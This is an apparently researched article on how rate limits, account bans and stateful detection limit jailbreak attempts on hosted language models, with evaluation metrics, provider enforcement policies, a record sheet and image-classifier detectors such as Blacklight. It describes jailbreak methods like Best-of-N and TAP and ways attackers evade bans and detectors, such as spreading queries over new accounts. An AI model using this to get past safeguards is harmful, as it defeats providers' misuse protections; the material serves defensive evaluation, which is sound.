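# Rate limits, account bans and stateful detection as limits on jailbreak attempts

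## What a jailbreak score per request measures and leaves out

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that sell access to language models test for jailbreaks before and after release, and researchers publish rankings of attacks and of defended models. Most published tests score each harmful request alone, with no memory of earlier requests and no penalty for failures. Besides refusing requests, a company running a live service can slow an account down, compare its requests with earlier ones, and close it. How much these measures limit an attacker depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, which a per-request score doesn't measure.

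Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) express a jailbreak as a short formula in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T (a rewording, a fictional frame, a cipher), and sends T(P). The model returns a response R, and the jailbreak succeeds if R fulfils the intent of P. Judging uses P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have made the request unrecognisable. Each request sent to the model, transformed or not, is one query.

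An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer of a commercial chatbot, sees only answers, refusals and error messages. They can rework a prompt after each refusal and try again. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can inspect and alter the model itself, and no provider counts their attempts.

Many providers run a safeguard classifier alongside the model. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It screens every exchange with a calculation on the model's internal activations that takes very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of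 queries, or one in 2,000. A flagged query is one that a safeguard marks as disallowed, correctly or not, and Cunningham and colleagues want the rate low because some flagged queries come from honest users. In a per-request test, a flag ends one attempt and has no further effect.

### A standard evaluation, step by step

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, make a good worked example because they count every try, which many evaluators do not. They start from a fixed set of 200 harmful requests taken from HarmBench, a public collection. They then pick the attacks, eleven in all. Three will be useful here:

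- Best-of-N sends randomly garbled variants of the same request until one works.
- TAP has a second language model draft prompts, drop the weak ones and refine the rest in the light of the target's replies.
- ReNeLLM has a second model rewrite the request and set it inside some other task.

Each attack can call the target model at most B times per request, and B is 100 in the main experiment. Refusals and blocked responses count towards the cap, and a batch of ten responses counts as ten calls. The target receives only the current prompt each time. A grader, here Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4, marks each response as a success or failure, and the run on that request stops at the first success or at the cap.

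The attack success rate follows directly. Let s_i(B) equal 1 if any of the first B responses to request i passes the grader, and 0 otherwise. Then, for n requests,

ASR@B = (1/n) × Σ s_i(B).

This is a share of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed, when evaluators usually report the fraction of goals met. Xu and colleagues, however, do divide by attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try for every request, it scores 1% by their count and about 63% by He and colleagues' count with B at 100.

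The cap on calls can decide which attack looks stronger. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, TAP beat Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% at 100 calls.

The grader matters at least as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in several ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model scored the responses against a written rubric. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

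Better graders also make mistakes. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy and 52.7% precision for HarmBench's own grader on a purpose-built test set, so nearly half the successes it reported there were false. Repeated attempts make this worse because one false positive among a hundred responses is enough to count the request as jailbroken. A grader can also be equally accurate on two systems but make different kinds of mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

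### The hidden assumptions

Even with a perfect grader, the score would rest on assumptions about the attacker's situation, most plainly that repeated tries carry no penalty. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack drew 392 responses per request, while the other drew a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap in scores largely reflected the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B a hundred times each, without disguising them. Half of the requests produced at least one response that the rubric-based grader counted as harmful help (an informal check by hand gave about 42%).

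He et al. do count attempts against a budget, arguing that unlimited calls misrepresent real attacks because attackers face quotas, abuse detection and account suspension. But a refused call uses no more of the budget than any other call. Multiplying their average number of calls per request by the 200 requests shows how much failure the budget allows. The figures below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

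| Attack | Attack success rate, up to 100 calls | Average calls per request | Total calls (approx.) | Failed calls (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54.5% | 64.2 | 12,800 | 12,700 |
| TAP | 85.0% | 27.5 | 5,500 | 5,300 |
| ReNeLLM | 98.5% | 3.8 | 760 | 560 |

A failed call is one the grader did not count as a success, and a live safeguard would not necessarily have flagged every one. Even so, Best-of-N failed well over a hundred times for each request it succeeded on. Against the newer GPT-5, with a different set of 100 requests, a cap of 20 calls per request and another grader, it succeeded on seven requests, so it must have failed at least 1,860 times.

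The calculation also depends on three other assumptions. The first is that failures don't add up, so the 12,700th counts no more against the attacker than the first. The second is that the attacker never loses access, so the last request on the list gets the same hundred tries as the first. The third is that no request is compared with another, although Best-of-N works by sending dozens of near-copies of one sentence, a pattern that would be easy to spot in a log.

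In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace these assumptions to research on image classifiers, where many published defences had failed once someone attacked them seriously. In an influential paper, Athalye and colleagues concluded from these failures that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". Eykholt and colleagues object that evaluators who follow this rule test the model in isolation from the system around it, which discourages work on defences outside the model.

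Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different resources. An attacker who runs thousands of iterations on a private copy of a model needs only computing power, and a defender should not assume the attacker lacks it. Against a hosted service, every iteration is a query that the provider receives and can store. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had already identified the underlying assumption that a defence must judge each input separately, without using earlier ones.

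Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 still judged attacks by success rate alone. Their proposed framework also measures the tokens and time an attack uses, but not the loss of the attacker's account.

### Speed, access and information

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes system safeguards from access safeguards. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a system, while access safeguards keep people who would misuse it from getting access. A per-request score measures the system safeguards. Rate limits, account bans and stateful detection make up much of what it leaves out.

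A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. At an illustrative limit of ten requests a minute, the Best-of-N run in the table would take about 21 hours and the ReNeLLM run about an hour and a quarter. The limit doesn't make any single query less likely to succeed, so it mainly delays a patient attacker.

Enforcement means warning, throttling, suspending or banning an account, rather than acting on a single request. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for a warning, and tells users that continued violations may lead to permanent closure of their account, though they can ask for a review. Most failed jailbreak attempts may have no visible consequence, but one that gets the account closed also prevents the attempts that would have followed on it.

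Stateful detection compares a new query with stored earlier ones, from one account or from many. The provider can learn from a sequence what no single query reveals, and an attacker who must avoid sending close variants learns less from each refusal. Chen and colleagues built such a detector for image classifiers and proposed cancelling the account as soon as the detector recognised an attack. They measured its strength by the number of accounts an attacker would have to create. However, similar queries don't always indicate an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from one security camera, which resemble each other as closely as attack queries do.

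### Where a per-request score is the right measure

The score per request is still useful for choosing between two classifiers, because enforcement would interfere with a like-for-like comparison. If a provider closed the tester's account after 40 tries against one classifier and 90 against the other, the results would mix the quality of the classifier with the strictness of the ban rule. Testing on exempt accounts, with enforcement switched off, avoids this problem.

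Cunningham and colleagues make a comparison of this kind, though they count serious failures per query sent rather than requests broken. They paid people to search for attacks that would get a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in substantial detail. The searchers found 13 in 695,000 queries against an older system (0.019 per thousand) and one in about 198,000 attempts against the newest (0.005 per thousand). A lower rate for the newest system is plausible, but one event is weak evidence for a rate. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four such attacks on average, with roughly a one in nine chance of finding one or none.

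The score also describes attackers whom enforcement does not reach. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware have no account to lose. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that providers of such models may need different practices from companies that sell access over the internet. For these attackers, it is nearly accurate to assume that attempts carry no penalty, and a success rate at 100 calls may even understate the model's vulnerability.

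Other attackers need very few queries because they start with a finished jailbreak, either developed on another model or copied from someone else. Chen and colleagues concede that their detector cannot catch an attack prepared entirely offline. In tests by He and colleagues, a single fixed template from CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of requests at the first call to Llama 3.1 8B. A ban after the tenth flagged query would come too late to stop most of those. The success rate at one call is the relevant measure for this attacker, and papers that report only a final score leave it out.

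## Recording the rate limits and account rules of a deployed service

An attacker banned after the tenth flagged query is far worse off than one banned after the thousandth, so an evaluator needs to know which to expect. Evaluators should record a service's rules before testing, because providers revise them often and the test itself may change how the provider treats the account. Rate limits are mostly public and exact, but providers describe their rules for closing accounts in general terms and don't publish most of the thresholds.

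### Rate limits and the time they cost

For each rate limit, the evaluator records the unit, the window and the scope. The unit is either requests or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The window is the period over which the provider counts them. The scope is what the limit applies to, which may be one access key, one account or a whole organisation.

Suppose a service allows r queries a day per account, and an attacker with k accounts wants to send Q queries. The run takes

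days = Q / (r × k).

At 200 queries a day per account, 10,000 queries take 50 days on one account and one day on 50 accounts. If each query independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one jailbreak is about 86% in both cases. But the slower run gives the provider 50 days to notice the attack or fix the weakness.

Deployed services usually set limits in several units at once. Anthropic's *Rate limits* covers its API, through which customers' software sends requests. On Start, the lowest of three standard tiers, an organisation can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, and receive up to 100,000 output tokens a minute. Assuming 1,000 tokens per prompt and 500 per reply, 10,000 queries would take 2.5 minutes under the request limit, 20 under the input limit and 50 under the output limit. The output limit is the tightest, so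 the run would take about 50 minutes. It would go faster if most replies were short refusals, because Anthropic counts only the tokens the model produces. Input cached from an earlier request doesn't count toward the input limit, which helps anyone who reuses one long opening. Limits this high suit businesses with heavy traffic and barely slow an attack.

The attacker may first reach the spending cap, which is $500 per calendar month on the Start tier. At an assumed ten cents per query, that allows 5,000 queries, after which the attacker would have to wait for the next month unless Anthropic raised the cap. The next two tiers have monthly caps of $1,000 and $200,000.

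The record also needs more than one entry for the time window. Anthropic refills the allowance continuously instead of resetting it at fixed times, and may apply a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. A separate "ramp limit" rejects sudden jumps in use. Requests that customers submit in bulk for later processing have their own limits. A Start customer can have 200,000 of them waiting, with up to 100,000 in one batch. Best-of-N could use this route because its attempts don't depend on earlier replies, but TAP could not queue its whole attack in advance because its later attempts do.

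Anthropic applies its rate limits to the organisation, so a second API key doesn't raise them. New organisations may start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which the company describes as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. Fifty new accounts may therefore provide much less than 50 times the standard allowance. Anthropic doesn't list the Evaluation limits, but each organisation can look up its own, and every API response includes the current limit and the remaining allowance. An evaluator should log those values during the test, since the published table may not match the account's limits.

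The log also has to record rate-limit errors separately from refusals. When a customer exceeds a limit, Anthropic's API returns error 429, with a further code if the cause was the spending cap or the ramp limit. A script that counts those errors as failed jailbreaks will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### What providers say about enforcement

The record of account rules includes what triggers action, the steps from warning to ban, the delay, what the action covers, and how to appeal.

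All three large American providers describe measures triggered by a customer's behaviour over time. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for API customers using GPT-5 and later models, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds receives an error and a warning email. Anthropic ties its API warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the customer's whole API account. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API, staff may manually review a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". None of these documents specifies how many flags trigger action, how much a severe flag counts or when old flags expire, although some social media platforms publish such rules for their strike systems.

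OpenAI completely blocks an individual end user after a single "high confidence policy violation", a measure it currently applies to biological and chemical risks. A failed jailbreak may also count as a violation, since Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* covers attempts to circumvent safety protections whether or not they work. None of the three companies discloses whether a refused request counts as much as an answered one.

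Human review happens at different stages. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, that trained staff assess flagged ChatGPT accounts and conversations in context. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a deeper automated review, followed by manual review "in certain cases".

The same card has the most detailed description of the steps short of a ban. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted users, or restrict the account's access to biological or cybersecurity capabilities. In cases of higher concern, it may suspend or ban the account. The model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

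The chance that a query succeeds can fall partway through a test run while the account stays open, and the evaluator may notice only a rise in refusals. Pooling the results from before and after the change would average over two different systems. Timestamps are worth recording because slower responses may be a warning sign. OpenAI may delay the start of a reply to a suspected user while it runs additional checks.

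Google's steps for the Gemini API run from an email through temporary limits and suspension to permanent closure. Anthropic lists warning, suspension and termination.

OpenAI uses a seven-day period in two ways. Under the general checks, an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning loses access after a stated period, usually seven days. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can revoke access first, and the seven days appear to be the length of the suspension. An attacker could keep working for a week in the first case but would lose a week in the second. Recording only "seven days" would hide this difference. I found no equivalent figure from Anthropic or Google.

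How useful a second account is depends partly on which accounts a ban covers. When OpenAI bans a ChatGPT user, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It doesn't explain how it recognises the same person. Google may restrict the user's entire Google account after repeated violations, so they could lose access to their email as well as the chatbot. None of the three providers says in these policies whether a ban extends to other accounts that share a payment card or device. Providers that require identity checks could also use them to link accounts.

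All three accept appeals, but an appeal may not restore access in time to keep a test on schedule. Anthropic warns that replies are currently slower than normal, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual end user's identifier.

### Published numbers

There is much less evidence of what a company actually does than of what its policies allow. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. The January 2026 edition gives a total of 1.45 million for July to December 2025, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025.

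A nearly eightfold rise in half a year shows that Anthropic closes accounts on a large scale. It provides very little evidence about jailbreaks, because Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from unsupported countries and for breaking its terms of service, and it doesn't break the total down by reason. Anthropic also doesn't report how many queries or flags came before each ban, which is the figure an evaluator needs most.

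Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because some people who lose an account by mistake never appeal, and those who do appeal probably have better cases than the average banned user.

The many jailbreak results in OpenAI's system card don't show how long an ordinary account could keep attempting jailbreaks before being banned. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak evaluations on the model without its production safeguards, and its outside testers used a special testing interface that told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Both are sensible ways to find weaknesses. The card's section on account enforcement gives no thresholds and no counts of warnings or bans.

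### One key, thousands of users

A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may send all its customers' requests through a single API key, so the provider sees thousands of people as one account.

A simple count of flags works badly for high-volume accounts. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier flagged one in 2,000 queries in real traffic. At that rate, a business sending a million requests a month would collect about 500 flags from ordinary use, or 17 a day. A rule that closed accounts at ten flags would close the business's account on the first day. A rule based on the share of traffic flagged would avoid this but could miss an attacker, because 100 additional flags would raise the share only from 0.05% to 0.06%.

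Providers deal with this by asking the business to label each request with a code for the person who made it. OpenAI calls the code a safety identifier, and Anthropic's equivalent is a user ID in the request's metadata. Both companies recommend hashing, which turns a username or email address into a string that doesn't reveal it. The codes let OpenAI block one end user without blocking the rest of the business. If a business doesn't send them, OpenAI may revoke access for the entire organisation under its cybersecurity checks.

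The labels are optional, though, and their reliability depends on the business that supplies them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, so a visitor who can start a new session may appear to be a new person. OpenAI also leaves it to the business to stop blocked users from signing up again. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that businesses warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders. An evaluator testing such a chatbot therefore needs to record both the provider's rules and the business's, and to find out whether the business sends identifiers.

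### Models resold through cloud platforms

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, and responsibility for the rate limits varies. On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic manages the limits, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. In that document, the starting limits apply to each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, whereas in Anthropic's documentation limits apply to the organisation. The AWS document also uses older tier names. When two documents conflict, the limits reported in live responses are the better guide.

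On Google Cloud, Google logs all prompts and responses for the resold models it designates "Advanced AI", including every version of Claude Fable and GPT Astra, and keeps them for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. Google can suspend the customer's access to its cloud services, which most businesses would miss more than access to one model. It is undisclosed whether a customer banned on one cloud platform could buy the same model on another.

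Requests may also pass through an intermediary. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that forwards requests to models from many developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the gateway converts the code identifying a customer's end user into whichever field the receiving provider uses, including for models served through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The gateway can also switch a request to another provider or model if the first is unavailable. A run may therefore combine several sets of account rules, which the evaluator can't separate without logging which provider and model answered each request.

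### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

A provider must store earlier queries to compare new ones with them, and retention periods vary. OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, while Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days. In the 50-day attack described earlier, a 30-day log would hold at most 6,000 of the 10,000 queries at any time, while a 55-day log would hold them all. If the attacker instead used 50 accounts for one day, either log would hold every query, but the provider would have to link the accounts to see the pattern.

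Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores none of their prompts or responses. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers judged each interaction individually. Yet OpenAI also says these customers can lose access after enough suspicious cybersecurity activity. Both statements can be true if OpenAI counts flags without keeping the flagged text. It could then ban a customer for repeated flags but could not compare one prompt with the previous one.

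OpenAI has since added an option called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or is encrypted so that OpenAI staff can't read it, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk.

Anthropic applies a stricter retention rule to its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* requires data from Fable and Mythos models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, on the grounds that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Businesses in regulated industries objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can hold the data, Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it, and flags go to the customer's own staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers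 can use Fable models with no retention, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply.

Two accounts using the same model can therefore face different defences. Defences may differ even within one organisation, because Anthropic sets data retention separately for each workspace, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. The record should include the workspace, its retention setting, and who receives the flags.

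### A record sheet

The sheet below covers Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own API, for an ordinary Start-tier organisation with default retention, as of December 2026. The entries come from the Anthropic documents discussed above, and "unknown" marks anything that can't be determined from them. An evaluator working with Anthropic can ask for the missing entries, but one working alone should leave them as unknown, because another company's rules aren't evidence of Anthropic's and a single ban during a test shows only where that account was stopped.

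| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request limit | 4,000 a minute | Documentation |
| Token limits | 500,000 uncached input and 100,000 output a minute | Documentation |
| Window | Continuous refill; bursts may trigger errors | Documentation |
| Limit on sudden growth | Applies; size unknown before testing | Documentation |
| Spending cap | $500 per calendar month | Documentation |
| Bulk requests | 200,000 waiting; 100,000 per batch | Documentation |
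| Scope of limits | Organisation; customer can set lower workspace limits | Documentation |
| Trigger for a warning | Repeated violations across the API account; number unknown | Stated policy |
| Trigger for a ban | Repeated usage-policy violations, unsupported location or breach of terms; number unknown | Stated policy |
| Ban for one severe flag | Unknown | None |
| Weight of refused requests | Unknown | None |
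| Human review before a ban | Unknown | None |
| Steps | Warning, suspension, termination; order and exceptions unknown | Stated policy |
| Delay from flag to action | Unknown | None |
| Reach of a ban | Account or organisation; payment card, device and linked accounts unknown | Stated policy |
| End-user identifiers | Optional, hashed; whether a block can stop at one user is unknown | Documentation |
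| Stored history | At least 30 days, then deletion unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer | Stated policy |
| Appeal | Form or request for review; response time unknown | Stated policy |
| Bans on this service | Unknown; 11.4 million across Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Published number |
| Tester's account | Ordinary; enforcement on | Set by evaluator |

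## How query histories reveal attacks on image classifiers

Providers keep query histories but publish very little about how they search them. Researchers who defend image classifiers have published much more, including their detectors' full settings and tests against known attacks.

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same thing. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the attacker started with a picture and a randomly chosen wrong label, and could change each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier returned a label but no confidence score.

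### Why attack queries look alike

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to make the wrong label more likely, but an attacker who sees only labels has to work this out from many small experiments. Chen and colleagues tested two well-known ways to do this.

To get a picture of a dog classified as a truck, NES starts with a picture of a truck and gradually makes it more like the dog picture while keeping the label "truck". At each step, it makes four slightly noisy copies of the current picture and sends the classifier 50 variants of each, for a total of 200 queries. It uses the share of variants labelled "truck" as a confidence score for each copy, then estimates the gradient from the four scores to choose the next change. At the default settings, a variant differs from its copy by at most 0.001 per colour value, about a quarter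 of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

The Boundary Attack also starts from an image of a truck, but follows the decision boundary, the line where the classifier's answer changes. It alternates small steps towards the dog image with small sideways steps in random directions, and keeps only the steps that still produce the answer "truck".

Neither method works well with widely spaced queries, because distant samples give a poor estimate of the local gradient and large steps lose track of the boundary. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired ordinary pictures.

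### The 2019 detector

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate history for each account. For every new picture it does the following:

1. An encoder, itself a small neural network, converts the picture into 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 nearest earlier pictures in that account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query as part of an attack.
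4. The provider bans the account, and the detector clears its history.

The encoder is there because comparing raw pixels is easy to fool. Adding 0.05 to every colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture barely changes how it looks, but moves it 2.77 units in pixel distance. The 50 variants in an NES step lie only about 0.03 units from their copy. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures, using the loss

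L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²).

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of a picture and a rotated, shifted or otherwise altered version of it, and e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two unrelated pictures. The first term pulls the encodings of one picture's versions together, and the second pushes those of unrelated pictures apart until the distance between them reaches m, which the researchers set at √10. Storing an encoding's 256 numbers also takes less space than storing the picture and exposes less of the user's data.

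Using 50 neighbours was a compromise. Averaging over more neighbours allowed a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the gain levelled off at around 50, and the detector can't flag anything until it has that many earlier queries.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would be flagged if one user sent them all in random order. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, so that user would set off about 50 false alarms, any of which could close the account. Most customers would send fewer pictures, with fewer that happened to look alike, but someone who photographs the same product all day could set off false alarms much more often. The researchers acknowledge that a live service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

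They also suggest delaying the ban by a random number of queries, so that the attacker can't tell which one caused it.

### A nearest-neighbour check by hand

A smaller version of the check uses three neighbours instead of 50, two numbers per picture instead of 256, and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose an account has sent pictures A to D. The next query is either E (another variant of the dog) or F (an unrelated picture of a ship).

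| Stored picture | Encoding | Distance to E (0.3, 0.4) | Distance to F (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| B: dog, altered | (0.3, 0) | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| C: dog, altered again | (0, 0.4) | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| D: truck | (6, 8) | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Mean of three nearest | | 0.4 | 5.9 |

The detector flags E and lets F through. Picture D has no effect on either result, so an attacker gains nothing by adding unrelated pictures to the history. If C were missing, E's three nearest neighbours would include the truck, the mean would rise to about 3.5, and E would pass. Averaging lets an honest user send a few versions of one photograph without losing the account.

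### Counting the accounts an attack uses up

Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker needs. They let each attack run until it produced one adversarial example and counted every detection as a lost account. Both attacks succeeded every time. On average, NES needed about 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack needed about 14,720 queries and set off 288.

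The detector's settings almost entirely determine these counts. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that a detector that clears its history after each flag can raise at most one flag every k + 1 queries, where k is the number of neighbours, or one in 51 when k is 50. The table compares that limit with the 2019 results and adds HSJA and QEBA, more efficient attacks based on the Boundary Attack, using the query counts Li and colleagues report.

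| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average queries | Queries ÷ 51 | Detections reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,376.5 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288.6 | 288 |
| HSJA | 1,205 | 23.6 | Not in the 2019 tests |
| QEBA | 1,009 | 19.8 | Not in the 2019 tests |

The detector caught both original attacks about as often as it could, but the number of accounts it closes depends just as much on how many queries the attack uses. Against HSJA or QEBA, the same detector could close only about 20 accounts per adversarial example. This comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used a different classifier and distortion is measured differently for these attacks. An evaluator who reports accounts lost should also report the number of queries and the minimum history the detector needs.

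Zheng and colleagues suggest dividing the number of detections by the maximum possible. They tested the detector on a different attack, which makes a classifier do another task, such as sorting medical images. When the attacker used only queries to the target, the detector made 83% to 97% of the maximum possible detections.

The measure also assumes that the attacker wants one particular picture misclassified. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after submitting about 13 ordinary pictures, too few to trigger the detector.

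### Why Blacklight rejects queries instead of banning accounts

Li and colleagues thought that bans would not stop a determined attacker because accounts were too easy to replace. They tested the 2019 detector against attackers who opened a new account after every ban and carried on the same attack. In one example, the detector caught 6 of 328 queries and the attack succeeded. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 1% to 2% of queries, and the attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence.

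A detector that flags at most one query in 51 can't catch much more than 2% of them, so the low percentage is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Chen and colleagues designed the detector to make attacks expensive, and the attacker in the example would still have lost six accounts. Whether that matters depends on what an account costs. But Li and colleagues are right that the classifier had already answered nearly all the queries the attacker needed.

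One fix is to put every customer's queries into a single history, so that changing accounts doesn't help. The 2019 detector is too slow for this because it compares each new picture with every stored one. With a million stored pictures, Li and colleagues measured 12 seconds per query, while the classification itself took 50 milliseconds.

Blacklight makes the shared history practical by storing hashes, short codes calculated from pieces of the picture. It first rounds the colour values into bands 50 levels wide, so most tiny changes disappear. It then puts the values in one long row and slides a 20-value window along it, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours), which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. Blacklight calculates a hash for each window and keeps the 50 with the highest numerical values as the picture's fingerprint.

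If two windows differ in even one rounded value, their hashes are unrelated. However, changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so most or all of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint usually stay the same. Blacklight flags a new picture if it shares more than 25 hashes with any single stored picture. It looks up matching hashes directly instead of searching the whole store. With a million pictures stored, hashing and checking a CIFAR-10 picture takes 4 to 8 milliseconds. Secret random values in the rounding and hashing make it harder for an attacker to predict the fingerprint.

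When Blacklight finds a match, it refuses to classify the picture but leaves the account open. Li and colleagues chose this partly because an honest user who triggers a false alarm then loses one answer instead of the whole account. But the attacker can keep sending queries, so rejection only works if the detector catches most of the attack's queries.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four classification tasks, with up to 100,000 queries per attempt. Blacklight detected every attempt, usually within two to eight queries, and no attack succeeded when it rejected the queries it flagged. It flagged more than 96% of the queries from seven of the attacks. For the eighth, the Boundary Attack, it needed 18 to 42 queries on average to detect an attempt, and on three of the tasks it missed more than a third of the queries. The Boundary Attack still never succeeded, even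 in a longer test of a million queries.

Blacklight reduced HSJA's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to zero, which is impressive. The zero for one version of NES on a set of handwritten digits is weak evidence that Blacklight works, because that attack succeeded only 1% of the time even with no defence.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of Blacklight on a classifier of film reviews. It caught over 99% of the queries from three attacks that alter the text, usually from the second query onward, and wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary queries.

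### False alarms from ordinary pictures

Because Blacklight compares pictures from all users, it may reject a harmless picture that resembles someone else's. Li and colleagues sent it a million randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, and it flagged 0.37% of them. They then collected 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search terms. The share flagged again averaged 0.37%, but ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The share was 1.74% for video frames of celebrities' faces.

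At a false positive rate of 0.37%, a service that receives a million honest pictures a day would reject 3,700 of them. The rate on Flickr would have been higher if the researchers hadn't first removed exact duplicates, about 1,000 per search term. Blacklight would automatically flag these because their fingerprints are identical.

Images from fixed cameras cause many more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports a test on sequences of 50 camera stills. At its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 harmless sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet test. Tuning it to stop flagging them cut its detection of real attack sequences to 53 and 41 out of 100. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who counted single frames rather than whole sequences. Still, a service that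 analyses security footage could hardly use the default settings.

The researchers' solution is to add a second check, based on the classifier's confidence scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift during an attack. The researchers expected no such pattern in ordinary camera stills, and used a standard statistical test to distinguish these from attacks. In the same experiment, the combined detector flagged every attack sequence and no harmless ones. It needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run the second check. I would want to see it tested on more kinds of footage, because a camera filming a street at dusk might also produce drifting scores.

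### PIHA and the choice of what to store

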